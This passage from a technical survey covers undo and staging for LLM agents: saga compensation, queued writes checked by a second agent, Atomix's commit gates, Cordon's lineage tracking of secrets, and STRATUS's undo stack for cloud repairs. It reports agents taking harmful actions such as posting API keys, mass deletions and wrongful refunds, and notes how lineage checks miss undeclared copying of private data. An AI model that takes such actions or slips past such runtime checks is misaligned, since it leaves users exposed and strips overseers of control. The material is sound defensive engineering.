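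WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?*, a post about the research, reports the Gemini totals, out of nine runs each, as eight for RAC, four for SagaLLM and three for ReAct. With so few runs, two equally reliable systems would differ by as much as RAC and SagaLLM did about 13% of the time, even if the runs were independent. The evidence is weaker still because the runs are three problems, each repeated three times.

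With GPT-5.4, RAC no longer outperformed a ReAct agent with good instructions, as both succeeded in six runs. RAC may therefore help weaker models more than stronger ones, but three problems are too few to be sure.

The group booking is the only one of the three problems that clearly requires the agent to undo finished work, and RAC went from two successes to none on it with the stronger model. The developers blame hallucinations. RAC relied on the model to find the undo tools and their inputs, suggest alternatives and decide what to do after the rollback, whereas a rollback that ran entirely in code wouldn't depend on which model the agent used. The developers tested RAC with hand-written pairs on the other seven problems, where it succeeded every time, but they report no such test for the group booking.

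RAC also recorded 15 compensations on the group booking with Gemini, apparently an average per run, although a single rollback needs only two. The agent had probably rebooked the first two flights after each rollback, and the third had failed again. If every cancellation cost $40, the fees would total $600 for a failed booking. WSO2 acknowledges that RAC doesn't account for cancellation fees. Limiting the number of rollbacks per task would be a simple remedy.

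SagaLLM can get stuck in a similar loop. When the developers removed its limits on the permanent breakdowns, it ran ten rounds of planning, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before stopping. *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025), a follow-up to SagaLLM, is designed to avoid this waste by repairing only the part of a plan that a disruption affects.

### Tools with no known undo

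If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a tool that searches for flights, but not for one that sends email.

Suppose the trip agent emails the client before discovering that there are no cars. RAC cancels the hotel and releases the flight. It finds no tool for recalling an email, so it skips that step and treats the rollback as complete. The client still has a confirmation for a cancelled trip, and nothing prompts the agent or the user to send a correction. If a model chose a tool for deleting messages as the undo, RAC would even record the email as compensated.

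The developers chose this rule because the opposite one would make RAC unusable. It would report an error every time a program printed text to the screen, for example, because there is no "unprint" function. They suggest that a future version could let the user decide whether the tool has side effects, or could ask a model.

Waghmare and Sufi make the opposite assumption, and Microsoft's orchestrator is somewhere in between:

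| System | What it assumes about a tool with no known undo | Flight search | Email to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | It has no side effects | Runs, and rollback skips it | Goes out, and rollback skips it |
| Microsoft's orchestrator | Its compensation has failed | Runs, but a later rollback needs a person's attention | Goes out, and a later rollback alerts a person |
| Waghmare and Sufi's classes | It is irreversible, unless a label shows otherwise | Waits for approval until someone labels it harmless | Waits for approval |

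Only the last rule protects the client, because it applies before the email goes out. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also checks for missing undo functions. After a rollback, its runtime reports effects that lack one as unresolved, so the operator at least knows that something is left to fix.

Treating every unknown tool as irreversible would be annoying at first, since most of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry only read data. But developers would have to label each harmless tool only once, while RAC's rule can miss an irreversible action every time an unknown tool runs. The problem is that an empty undo field can mean either "nothing to undo" or "no way to undo it". A developer can fix this by adding a separate field for whether the tool changes anything and having the runtime ask for approval if both fields are empty. The runtime would then run the screen-printing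 program without asking and hold the email for approval.

WSO2 similarly recommends that users require human approval for irreversible actions with significant effects. It says RAC's guarantee covers only actions that someone can reverse or compensate for and failures that the system can detect. But RAC doesn't request human approval by default, so a developer who installs it without reading the advice doesn't get that protection.

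### Undoing only part of a task

RAC undoes everything in its log. If the rental company has no cars, RAC cancels the hotel and flight too, even if the user would have been happy to take taxis. SagaLLM's dependency graph could in principle limit the cancellations to bookings that depend on the car, but partial undo also has dangers.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up three people's calendars, picks a time and sends invitations, then discovers that the calendar data was out of date. The runtime could easily return to the first step and find a better time, but the invitations for the old time are already in three inboxes.

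Their system, DART, permits a partial rollback only if no later step has committed work that used the result and the rollback doesn't cross an effect that the rules forbid undoing. It correctly handled all the cases of this kind that Yang and colleagues tested, and a safety check in five domains found no harmful rollbacks. However, people have to write and review the rules about which results each step uses. If DART blocks a partial rollback, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues regard this as always safe, but in the calendar example, a rerun would send everyone a second invitation unless something canceled the first.

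### Dividing the work between code and model

Code should keep the log, choose the order of compensations, create idempotency keys, retry failed compensations and limit the number of rollbacks. These jobs have definite right answers, and a model that omits one of six bookings from a rollback in a long conversation can leave a customer paying for it.

Code should also specify the undo tool and its inputs for any tool that the agent uses regularly. WSO2 prefers to take the undo tool from MCP annotations and let a model find the inputs. This saves developers some work, but an airline's confirmation number is in the same place in every reply, so there is little reason to have a model find it each time. A mistake could cancel the wrong passenger's flight. It would be safer for a model to match each tool with its undo tool and draft the inputs during setup, and for the developer to run each undo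 on a test account before relying on it.

Models are more useful for questions that nobody could have answered in advance. After a rollback, a model can decide whether to try another hotel, change the dates or give up. If the client has received a wrong confirmation, it can write a tactful correction.

In each of these cases, the model can propose an action without the authority to carry it out. *Mnemosyne* (2026) bases its whole design on this separation. A model may suggest a repair to a failed task, but the suggestion must pass the same checks as any new request, and only the transaction software can commit it.

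## Holding effects back until a task has been checked

Compensation can only add a second effect to the first, so it can't recall a sent email or a leaked passport number. Staging avoids the need to undo an effect by holding it inside the runtime until the task passes a check. When the agent calls the email tool, the runtime stores the message instead of sending it. If the check fails, the runtime deletes the message, so nobody outside sees it.

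Putting the email last in a saga gives some of the same protection, but the developer has to know the steps in advance. With staging, the agent can write the email at any point, because the runtime decides when to send it.

### Queuing every write

GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, uses a simple form of staging for agents that help maintain code. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the agent has permission to read a project but not to change it. To post a comment or open a pull request (a proposed change to the code), it adds a request to a queue. After the agent exits, separate software drops requests of any type the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text.

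GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds a second AI agent, also without write permission, that checks the queued requests for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, none of the requests go out. The first agent can't bypass the queue with a shell command because it never holds a key that can change the project.

Sometimes one queued request depends on another, as when an agent wants to report a bug and mention the report's number in a comment. The report has no number until GitHub creates it, so the agent uses a temporary identifier. The software that carries out the queue later replaces it with the real number, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026). A preview mode lets people see what the queued requests would do without carrying them out.

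GitHub considers human approval of every request a bottleneck and doesn't rely on it. It acknowledges that an agent can still post something that looks legitimate but doesn't suit the situation. Under a limit of three pull requests, for example, all three could be bad.

Queuing every action wouldn't work for the trip. The agent has to know whether the hotel has a room before it can sensibly reserve a car in the same city, and it can't find out while the hotel booking is still in the queue.

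### Three kinds of effect in Atomix

Atomix, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore holds back only some effects. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that tells Atomix what the tool may change and which class its effect belongs to:

| Effect class | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Runs at once and returns the real reply | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs the compensating action | Booking the hotel |
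| Bufferable | Waits in a private staging area | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards the change | Saving the itinerary to a local file |
| Irreversible | Waits at a gate | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards the call | Emailing the client |

Some tools could go in more than one class. For example, Atomix can hold back a change to a local file, or it can make the change immediately and restore the old contents later.

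Atomix groups calls into a transaction, which should cover the smallest piece of work whose effects belong together. For the trip, that would be the three bookings and the email. The transaction then goes through these stages:

1. **Open.** The agent calls its tools, and Atomix records what each call read and what it may change.
2. **Sealed.** Once every call has returned or stopped, the orchestrator seals the transaction. If a late call tries to add another effect, Atomix aborts the whole transaction. Without this rule, an agent could pass the check and then add a second email.
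3. **Waiting.** Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. **Checking.** Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. It also runs any check that the developer has supplied, called a pre-commit hook.
5. **Committed or aborted.** Atomix either releases the waiting effects or discards them and compensates for the ones that have already happened.

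The third stage uses a counter that only goes up. Atomix gives each piece of work a number from this counter, called an epoch, so later work has a higher epoch. Each resource, such as a customer's order, has a frontier that marks how far the earlier work on it has finished. A transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change,

where e(T) is the highest epoch among T's reads and effects. The orchestrator raises a resource's frontier to a given epoch only after all work with a lower epoch on that resource has committed or aborted.

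Suppose the trip has epoch 8, and another agent's task, with epoch 5, is spending from the same travel budget. The budget's frontier can't reach 8 until the other task has finished, so the trip has to wait. An agent working on a different budget wouldn't delay it. When the other task finishes, Atomix checks whether the budget record's version number has gone up since the trip agent read it. If it has, the trip agent planned with an old balance, so Atomix aborts the trip and schedules another attempt.

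This rule prevents agents from interfering with one another, but it doesn't test whether an agent did the right thing. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that made no sense for the task, it committed all 22, but with a suitable pre-commit hook it committed none.

### The wrong week again

Suppose the developer has supplied a hook that shows the user the whole trip before it commits. The agent again picks the wrong week:

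1. The agent holds the flight, books the hotel and reserves the car. Atomix runs these calls at once, so the agent gets real confirmation numbers.
2. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix stores the message and returns a placeholder reply, which acknowledges that the email is in the queue.
3. The agent finishes, and the orchestrator seals the transaction.
4. No other agent is working on these bookings, so the trip doesn't have to wait. The hook shows the user the bookings and the unsent email, and the user notices the wrong dates.
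5. Atomix cancels the bookings, in reverse order as a saga would, and discards the email.

The user loses the $40 hotel fee, but the client never receives the wrong dates. Atomix also reports leftover costs like the fee as "unresolved", whereas Microsoft's orchestrator would mark the saga as completed without reporting them.

The developer could have saved the $40 by putting the hotel booking behind the gate too. But then the agent would have had a placeholder instead of a room, and somebody else could have booked the last room while the user was reading. Running the booking immediately also makes it visible to others before commit, as in a saga.

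The placeholder has to be accurate. If it read "sent", the agent might tell the user that the client knew about the trip, and Atomix might then discard the message. Atomix reports the final outcome after the commit or abort, so the agent should wait for that report before telling the user what it has done.

### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery from failed calls. They ran customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and made calls fail at random. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes:

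| Method | No added failures (10 runs) | 10% of calls fail (30 runs) | 30% of calls fail (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Checkpoint and replay restores the workflow's saved state and repeats the calls. Try-confirm-cancel requires each tool to offer a tentative version of its action that the runtime can later confirm or cancel. Three other methods also scored between 3% and 7% at the highest failure rate.

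Atomix and checkpoint-and-replay succeeded in 17 and 16 runs at that rate, a statistical tie. They also tied in a larger test, with 114 runs each and 10% of calls failing.

The large gaps between Atomix and the other methods depend on how calls fail. If 30% of calls fail independently, a task with ten calls has a 97% chance of at least one failure. Real outages tend to come in bursts. When Mohammadi and colleagues simulated bursts, with about 12% of calls failing overall, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection. They wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results don't measure commercial products.

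The second test is more relevant to staging. The researchers created 500 cases in which an email should not go out, for example because a tool had failed or a plan had become out of date:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locking, logging and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
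| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Checkpoint and replay did much worse here than in the first test, because repeating a call can send another email.

Two older methods did as well as Atomix but took more work to set up. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that try-confirm-cancel needs about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

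The zero result depends on the email tool being classified correctly. When it was misclassified, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Such mistakes are realistic, given how often the reviewer of Waghmare and Sufi's registry disagreed with it. Developers should put any tool they're unsure about behind the gate, because holding back a harmless tool only causes a delay, while a misclassified email tool can send invalid emails to clients.

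### Conflicts between agents

Two agents can produce a bad result even if each does its own job correctly. *CoAgent* gives an example from a Kubernetes system. A faulty update has left three services running the wrong software. One agent has to find and repair them, while another has to create a trial copy of one of the services for the next release:

1. The first agent lists the services that need repair. The trial copy doesn't exist yet, so it isn't on the list.
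2. The second agent looks up which software the original service is running and creates a copy with the same faulty software.
3. The first agent repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents report success, but the copy still has the faulty software. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right software. Giving each agent its own services to change wouldn't have helped, because the agents never changed the same service. The second agent went wrong because it read a value that was about to change.

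Databases usually prevent such conflicts with locks or with optimistic concurrency control, which restarts any transaction that relied on out-of-date data. *Position* points out that an agent would hold its locks while its model was running, and that restarting discards expensive work.

*CoAgent* tested both methods on ten sets of tasks with frequent conflicts. Locking made the agents only 4% faster than working one at a time, and they often waited for each other's locks. Starting again after a conflict was 7% slower than working one at a time and used 83% more tokens. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

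CoAgent's own runtime sets the agents' order in advance but lets them work at the same time. If an agent earlier in the order changes something a later one has read, the runtime notifies the later agent, whose model decides whether to change its plan. In the example, the second agent would only have to change the copy's software. Compared with running the agents one at a time, the runtime was 40% faster, used 15% more tokens, and came within 5% on correctness. A notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials, even with an inexpensive model.

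The runtime can undo most changes that happen in the wrong order, but it can't undo emails or payments, so it holds each one until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

### Which changes should stop an action

The last check before an effect goes out can be too strict. Suppose the hotel changes its record after the trip agent has read it. The record gets a new version number whether the hotel adds a photo of the lobby or withdraws free cancellation, but only the withdrawal should stop the booking.

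Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three checks on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Before each operation took effect, another program changed something in the database:

| The check blocks an action if | Harmless changes that blocked an action | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0 |
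| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 0 |
| The action no longer meets its stated safety conditions | 0% | 0 |

The 80% comes from the mix of changes in the test. The second check blocks every action whose record has changed, and four-fifths of the harmless changes affected that record. A company whose records rarely change would see fewer unnecessary blocks. Atomix's version check works the same way, so it could abort a valid trip because someone added a note to the travel budget.

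The third check looks best in the table, but it relies on conditions that somebody has to write. When Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, the check missed all five. For the hotel booking, a developer might require that the room is still available, costs no more than $200 and allows cancellation. Those conditions would still let the agent book the room after the client had moved the meeting to another city.

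The runtime should also store the version number rather than rely on the model to supply it. In one variant of the second check, the model had to report the number it had seen, and some small models often reported a different one. If another program's change then happened to bring the record to that number, the check passed, and about 5% of decisions led to unsafe actions. No decisions led to unsafe actions when the runtime stored the number.

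### Following a secret through a task

Atomix controls when an email can be sent, but whether it should be sent can depend on where its contents came from. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads a log that contains an API key (a password that programs use), summarizes the log, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message for the on-call team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they could post the key in Slack. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key could miss it if the summary had encoded it or split it up.

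Cordon is a runtime that checks the task as a whole. It has three main parts:

- **Shadow state.** The agent works on a private copy of local files. It can see its own changes, but the real files stay the same until commit.
- **An outbox.** Messages and other outside effects wait here, with a record of their destination and contents.
- **Lineage.** Cordon gives each result an identifier and records which earlier results it came from. In the example, the record runs from the log to the summary to the Slack message.

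Before commit, Cordon looks for any path from a secret to a destination that has no authorization to receive it. The Slack message is at the end of such a path, so Cordon can stop it without finding the key in the text. The full rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

A task T may commit only if it satisfies the constraints C (the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy), all its outside effects E are still being held back, and Cordon can still reverse its local writes W and deletions D.

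Checking a whole task also catches harm that builds up over several actions. In one test, a cleanup command would have deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to delete them. Cordon counted the pending deletions together, found that they exceeded a limit and discarded them.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent without protection took the harmful action in every workflow, and Cordon stopped it each time. The researchers also wrote adapters that imitated existing defenses, such as sandboxes and output filters. These stopped the harmful action in 14 workflows, detected it only after the harm in another five and missed it in 26.

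This comparison favors Cordon because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapters, and the workflows test the kinds of violation that Cordon's own rules define. They also tested each workflow with only one type of existing defense, so the figure of 14 doesn't measure how well a sandbox, a filter and human approval would work together. The result is good evidence that Cordon enforces its rules, but weaker evidence that it would stop three times as many real accidents.

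Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary tasks. Agents scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, and 100% with or without it on part of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. These scores measure whether agents finished their tasks, not how often Cordon would hold up a harmless summary of a log that happened to contain a key.

The hardest part is recording lineage accurately. A model can read a private file and later write a sentence based on it, but the runtime can detect only the file going in and the sentence coming out, so a lineage check can miss the link between them. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Cordon and several other systems to compare them with their own, which protects the memory that agents share. In one group of tests, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, then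 acted on the summary. All nine systems failed every case with all five models. These tests used a rebuilt version of Cordon. The original records some of these links itself, but it would still miss the effects of any link that isn't recorded.

A runtime could treat everything the model writes after reading a secret as possibly containing it. This would close much of the gap, but an agent that had read one key would need approval for every later message. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard applies a similar rule to data that could leave the system.

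Li and colleagues also apply staging to the conclusions agents record. Suppose a support agent notes that an order qualifies for a refund. The note starts as a draft, and the runtime blocks the refund until the note passes checks on where it came from, whether it's still current, and whether it contradicts an existing record. In 24 simulated refund tasks, this system caused no wrongful refunds with any of the five models. With GPT-5.5, a version of Cordon that the researchers had extended to withdraw mistaken notes caused harm in a quarter of the tasks. Li and colleagues designed these tests around the problems their system addresses, so the results show what the system does better than they show how often agents need it.

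### When waiting causes problems

Some agents can't continue with a placeholder. The trip agent can finish without a reply from the client. But suppose it has to email the hotel to ask whether the room is wheelchair accessible. It needs the answer to finish the task, but the email is held until the task is finished. *CoAgent* describes the same problem with live systems, where an agent repairing Kubernetes has to apply a new configuration to see whether it fixes the fault.

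A developer can solve this by splitting the task, so that the question to the hotel is one transaction, with its own check, and the bookings are another. That works well for a harmless question. But if the first transaction contains something that matters, such as a promise to the client, the system can't take it back when the second transaction fails.

Delay can also do harm. The Slack message in Cordon's example tells people about an outage, so holding it until the agent has finished its repair note could make the outage last longer. In Cordon's tests, a policy of approving every risky action raised the average task time from about 26 to 31 seconds, but a real user might be asleep when approval is needed. If the trip waits for approval over a weekend, the flight hold and the car's free cancellation may expire.

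Other agents can cause delays too. In Atomix, an agent that gets stuck stops the frontier from advancing on every resource it has touched, so its unfinished work can hold up another agent's email until the orchestrator gives up on the stuck agent. A developer should set a maximum wait for each held effect and decide what happens when that time runs out. An urgent alert might go out with a short automatic check, while an unapproved payment should expire.

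Finally, staging can't make several outside effects all-or-nothing. Suppose the trip includes a non-refundable train ticket as well as the email. Atomix holds both, then releases them one after the other. If the email service fails after Atomix buys the ticket, the user has a ticket but the client hasn't been told about the trip. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes the same limit. A runtime can update all its internal records together, but aborting the update can't retract an email or payment.

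Avoiding this would take two-phase commit or something similar, which ordinary email doesn't support. Atomix instead retries the failed call a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out. Whoever finishes the job needs that record, because repeating the whole release could buy a second ticket.

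## Restoring saved state after an agent has changed it

Staging can stop a harmful change only if a check catches it before commit. If an agent overwrites 50 customer records and nobody notices until the afternoon, it is too late for the runtime to block the change. But the company controls its own database, so it can restore the records exactly if it saved the right information beforehand.

A snapshot saves everything at one moment. A version history keeps successive versions of a file or record. An undo stack lists an agent's changes in order, with the information needed to undo each one, and the runtime reverses them starting with the latest. Ordinary scripts can keep a similar record. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use scripts for critical tasks such as updating a database, partly because a script can write an "undo file" containing the original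 state or the exact inverse operation.

Suppose the company takes a snapshot every midnight, and the agent damages the 50 records at 3 p.m. Restoring the snapshot repairs them but discards 15 hours of everyone else's work. An undo stack could repair those 50 records and leave the rest alone, but it doesn't record changes made outside the runtime, such as those made by a shell command. A company therefore needs snapshots even if its agents have an undo stack.

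### Restoring the agent as well as its files

An agent's context, the text that the model sees, is also state. It includes the user's request, the agent's earlier calls and their results. Restoring an earlier context removes the record of what the agent has done since, but doesn't undo its changes to files. Restoring only the files leaves those changes recorded in the context, so the agent continues as if they were still there.

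Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system saves a checkpoint

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ),

where cₜ is the context and sₜ is the state of the workspace, the folder in which the agent works. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

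In one test, an agent had to repair part of Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and then build a catalog of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that could only continue from there made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. One that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its repairs each time, and did not complete the task in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind completed the task. It returned to the point before it built the catalog, so it kept the repairs, and its note warned against the wrong setting.

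Zhuang and colleagues ran 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and removed parts of the system in turn:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, and keeps the note | 87.8% |
| Restores files but not context | 65.9% |
| No rewind, so the agent keeps going | 62.2% |
| Restores files and context, but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores context but not files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than having no rewind, probably because the agent had to work among changes it no longer remembered making. Restoring everything without the note was also worse than no rewind, since the agent could repeat its mistake.

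The size of the improvement depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had missed, and few users give such prompt and accurate feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another group made, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from the beginning lowered it from 78.7% to 70.8%.

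AgentRewind restores only the workspace. If the agent has sent a request to an outside service, rewinding doesn't recall it.

### An undo stack for cloud systems

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to live cloud systems. It uses a group of agents to repair faults without waiting for a human engineer. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it and a fourth undoes failed repairs. The main danger is that an attempted repair makes the fault worse.

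STRATUS measures how bad a state s is with the formula

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|.

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service commitments, such as missed response times, and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. If every weight is 1, a system with three alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 6. A complete crash has infinite severity.

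The repair agent works in transactions:

1. It records the current state and severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS adds the command and the affected object's earlier state to a stack.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. It commits if the system hasn't crashed and the severity hasn't risen. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the changes on the stack, starting with the latest.

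If the agent changes a program's configuration twice and then deletes a Kubernetes pod, STRATUS's undo agent recreates the pod, restores the configuration from before the second change, and then restores the one from before the first. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because engineers give it a description of the system they want, and it keeps adjusting the real system to match. To undo a change, STRATUS restores the old description, and Kubernetes changes the system back.

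STRATUS is designed to refuse any command it can't undo, or to replace it with one it can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. It also prohibits some commands outright, including deleting a namespace, which can hold a whole group of programs.

Chen and colleagues give examples of how the severity might change during a repair. In one, the agent takes a machine out of use, moves its programs elsewhere and adjusts the number of copies running. The severity rises from 12 to 18 while the programs are moving, then falls to 9. Since 9 is less than 12, the agent commits. In another, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version of its software and starts three copies. The severity rises from 15 to 24, then to 30, so the agent aborts and the undo agent returns the severity to 15.

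### The guarantee and its assumptions

STRATUS aims to guarantee that the severity between transactions never exceeds its level when the fault was first detected. Chen and colleagues call this Transactional No-Regression. If the initial severity is b, the guarantee is

μ(s) ≤ b for every state s outside a transaction.

The proof uses induction to show that no sequence of these steps can end with severity above b. Severity starts at b, so it is enough to check that each step keeps it at or below b. The detection and diagnosis agents only read data, so they leave severity unchanged. A committed repair can't raise it, because the agent commits only if the new severity is no higher than the old one. An aborted repair returns the system to its earlier state, whose severity was already at most b.

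The proof relies on three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent can change the system at any moment.
- **Exact undo.** After an abort, the undo agent restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Limited length.** No transaction has more than 20 commands.

Exact undo matters most because small errors left by failed repairs can accumulate. Suppose each failed repair leaves behind one extra alert, which adds one point to the severity score. The next attempt's result would be compared with this slightly worse state, so nine failed repairs could raise the severity from 15 to 24 without breaking the commit rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems.

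The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system. If a disk failed during a repair for unrelated reasons, the severity would rise whatever the agent did, and the agent could abort a good repair as a result.

Customers also experience the severity during a transaction. The rise from 12 to 18 is hidden from the other agents, but anyone using the service at that moment may notice it. The 20-command limit restricts how long this can last. Chen and colleagues chose it after finding that agents' success rates leveled off at about 15 steps, so it is based on how many commands a repair needs rather than how much harm 20 commands can do.

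Finally, the formula misses any harm that doesn't trigger an alert, break a commitment or disable a machine. Deleting last month's invoices might do none of these, so the commit rule would accept it. Only the separate restrictions on commands could prevent it.

### Whether undo helped STRATUS

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on simulated cloud systems from two benchmarks. It repaired 69.2% of the faults in AIOpsLab, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. In ITBench, it repaired 50%, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. They also tested versions without undo or retries:

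| Version | AIOpsLab, of 13 faults | ITBench, of 18 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

Retries helped on both benchmarks, but undo helped only on AIOpsLab. In ITBench, eight of the faults disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected pods, and the benchmark's software didn't reintroduce the faults. Many of the agent's bad changes were also easy to spot and fix on the next attempt. Undo helps most when a failed repair leaves lasting damage that makes the next attempt harder.

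With the extra attempts, STRATUS took about 13.5 minutes and cost 88 cents for an AIOpsLab fault, compared with under four minutes and 21 cents for the next best agent. The benchmark has only 13 faults, so the size of the benefit from undo is uncertain. The success rates also count repaired systems, whereas the guarantee is about not making systems worse. Testing the guarantee would require comparing the severity before and after the failed repairs.

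### A colleague's later edit

The lock in STRATUS stops two of its agents from changing the system at once, but it doesn't stop a human engineer. If an engineer improves a configuration after an agent has changed it, restoring the version from before the agent's change would erase the engineer's work too.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, and in some cases a colleague edited it afterwards. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file:

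| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept |

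A three-way merge compares three versions of a file: the one before the agent's edit, the one just after it and the current one. The program can work out what the agent changed from the first two, and what a colleague changed afterwards from the last two. If the changes are in different places, it can undo the agent's and keep the colleague's. If they overlap, it leaves the file as it is for a person to resolve.

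A merge is based only on where the changes are, not on what they mean. If the agent changed a price in one paragraph and the colleague then used it to calculate a total in another, the merge would restore the old price but keep the total calculated from the agent's price. Somebody should therefore read the merged file.

Databases need a similar precaution. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with SQLite, the agent's tool committed each update before returning, so a later rollback command had nothing to roll back. Restoring the old value required a saved copy, and Waghmare and Sufi restored it only if the record still contained the agent's value. For example, if the agent changed a budget from $1,000 to $800, the undo would set it back to $1,000 only if it was still $800. If a colleague had since changed it to $700, the undo would do nothing. In the tests, this method preserved later edits to the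 same record and to other records.

### The Git label that was wrong

Git stores a project's history as a series of saved versions called commits. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts the commit tool in R1, the class for actions that an agent can reverse exactly. The documented undo moves the project's history back by one commit and leaves the files unchanged. In the ordinary cases they tested, this restored everything they measured.

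The undo failed when the commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps markers that record where the other work came from. The undo restored the history and the files but not these markers. The project looked the same as before, but the next commit would be recorded as an ordinary one instead of a merge. The R1 label is therefore wrong for this undo when the commit completes a merge, though another procedure might restore the markers.

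The same command can also undo the wrong person's work. If a colleague commits after the agent, going back one commit removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's in place. A simple check that the agent's commit is still the latest prevented this in both tests.

### Drafts in a closed browser tab

An agent that controls a web browser may close a tab in which the user was writing. Waghmare and Sufi measured what came back when they reopened the closed tab:

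| Draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, with nothing saved by the page | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, with every change saved on the computer | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, with only the first edit saved | Full draft | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, with nothing saved by the page | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the address in a new tab instead recovered only what the page had saved, in all three browsers. No single label for "close tab" can be right everywhere, because recovery depends on the page, the browser and how the user tries to get the draft back. Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, which may also have contributed to the difference.

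All these experiments used small files and short made-up drafts. They show how an undo can fail but not how often. The later edits always came before the undo began, so the experiments did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change while the undo is running.

### Checkpoints in coding agents

Coding agents let users restore files and conversations themselves. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one such feature, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe the equivalent in Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor:

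| | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves a checkpoint | Before each user prompt | After file changes and terminal commands |
| What it saves | Files that the agent changes with its editing tools | All files in the workspace |
| What the user can restore | Files, conversation or both | Files, task history or both |
| How long checkpoints last | The latest 100 in a session, for about 30 days by default | No default limit |

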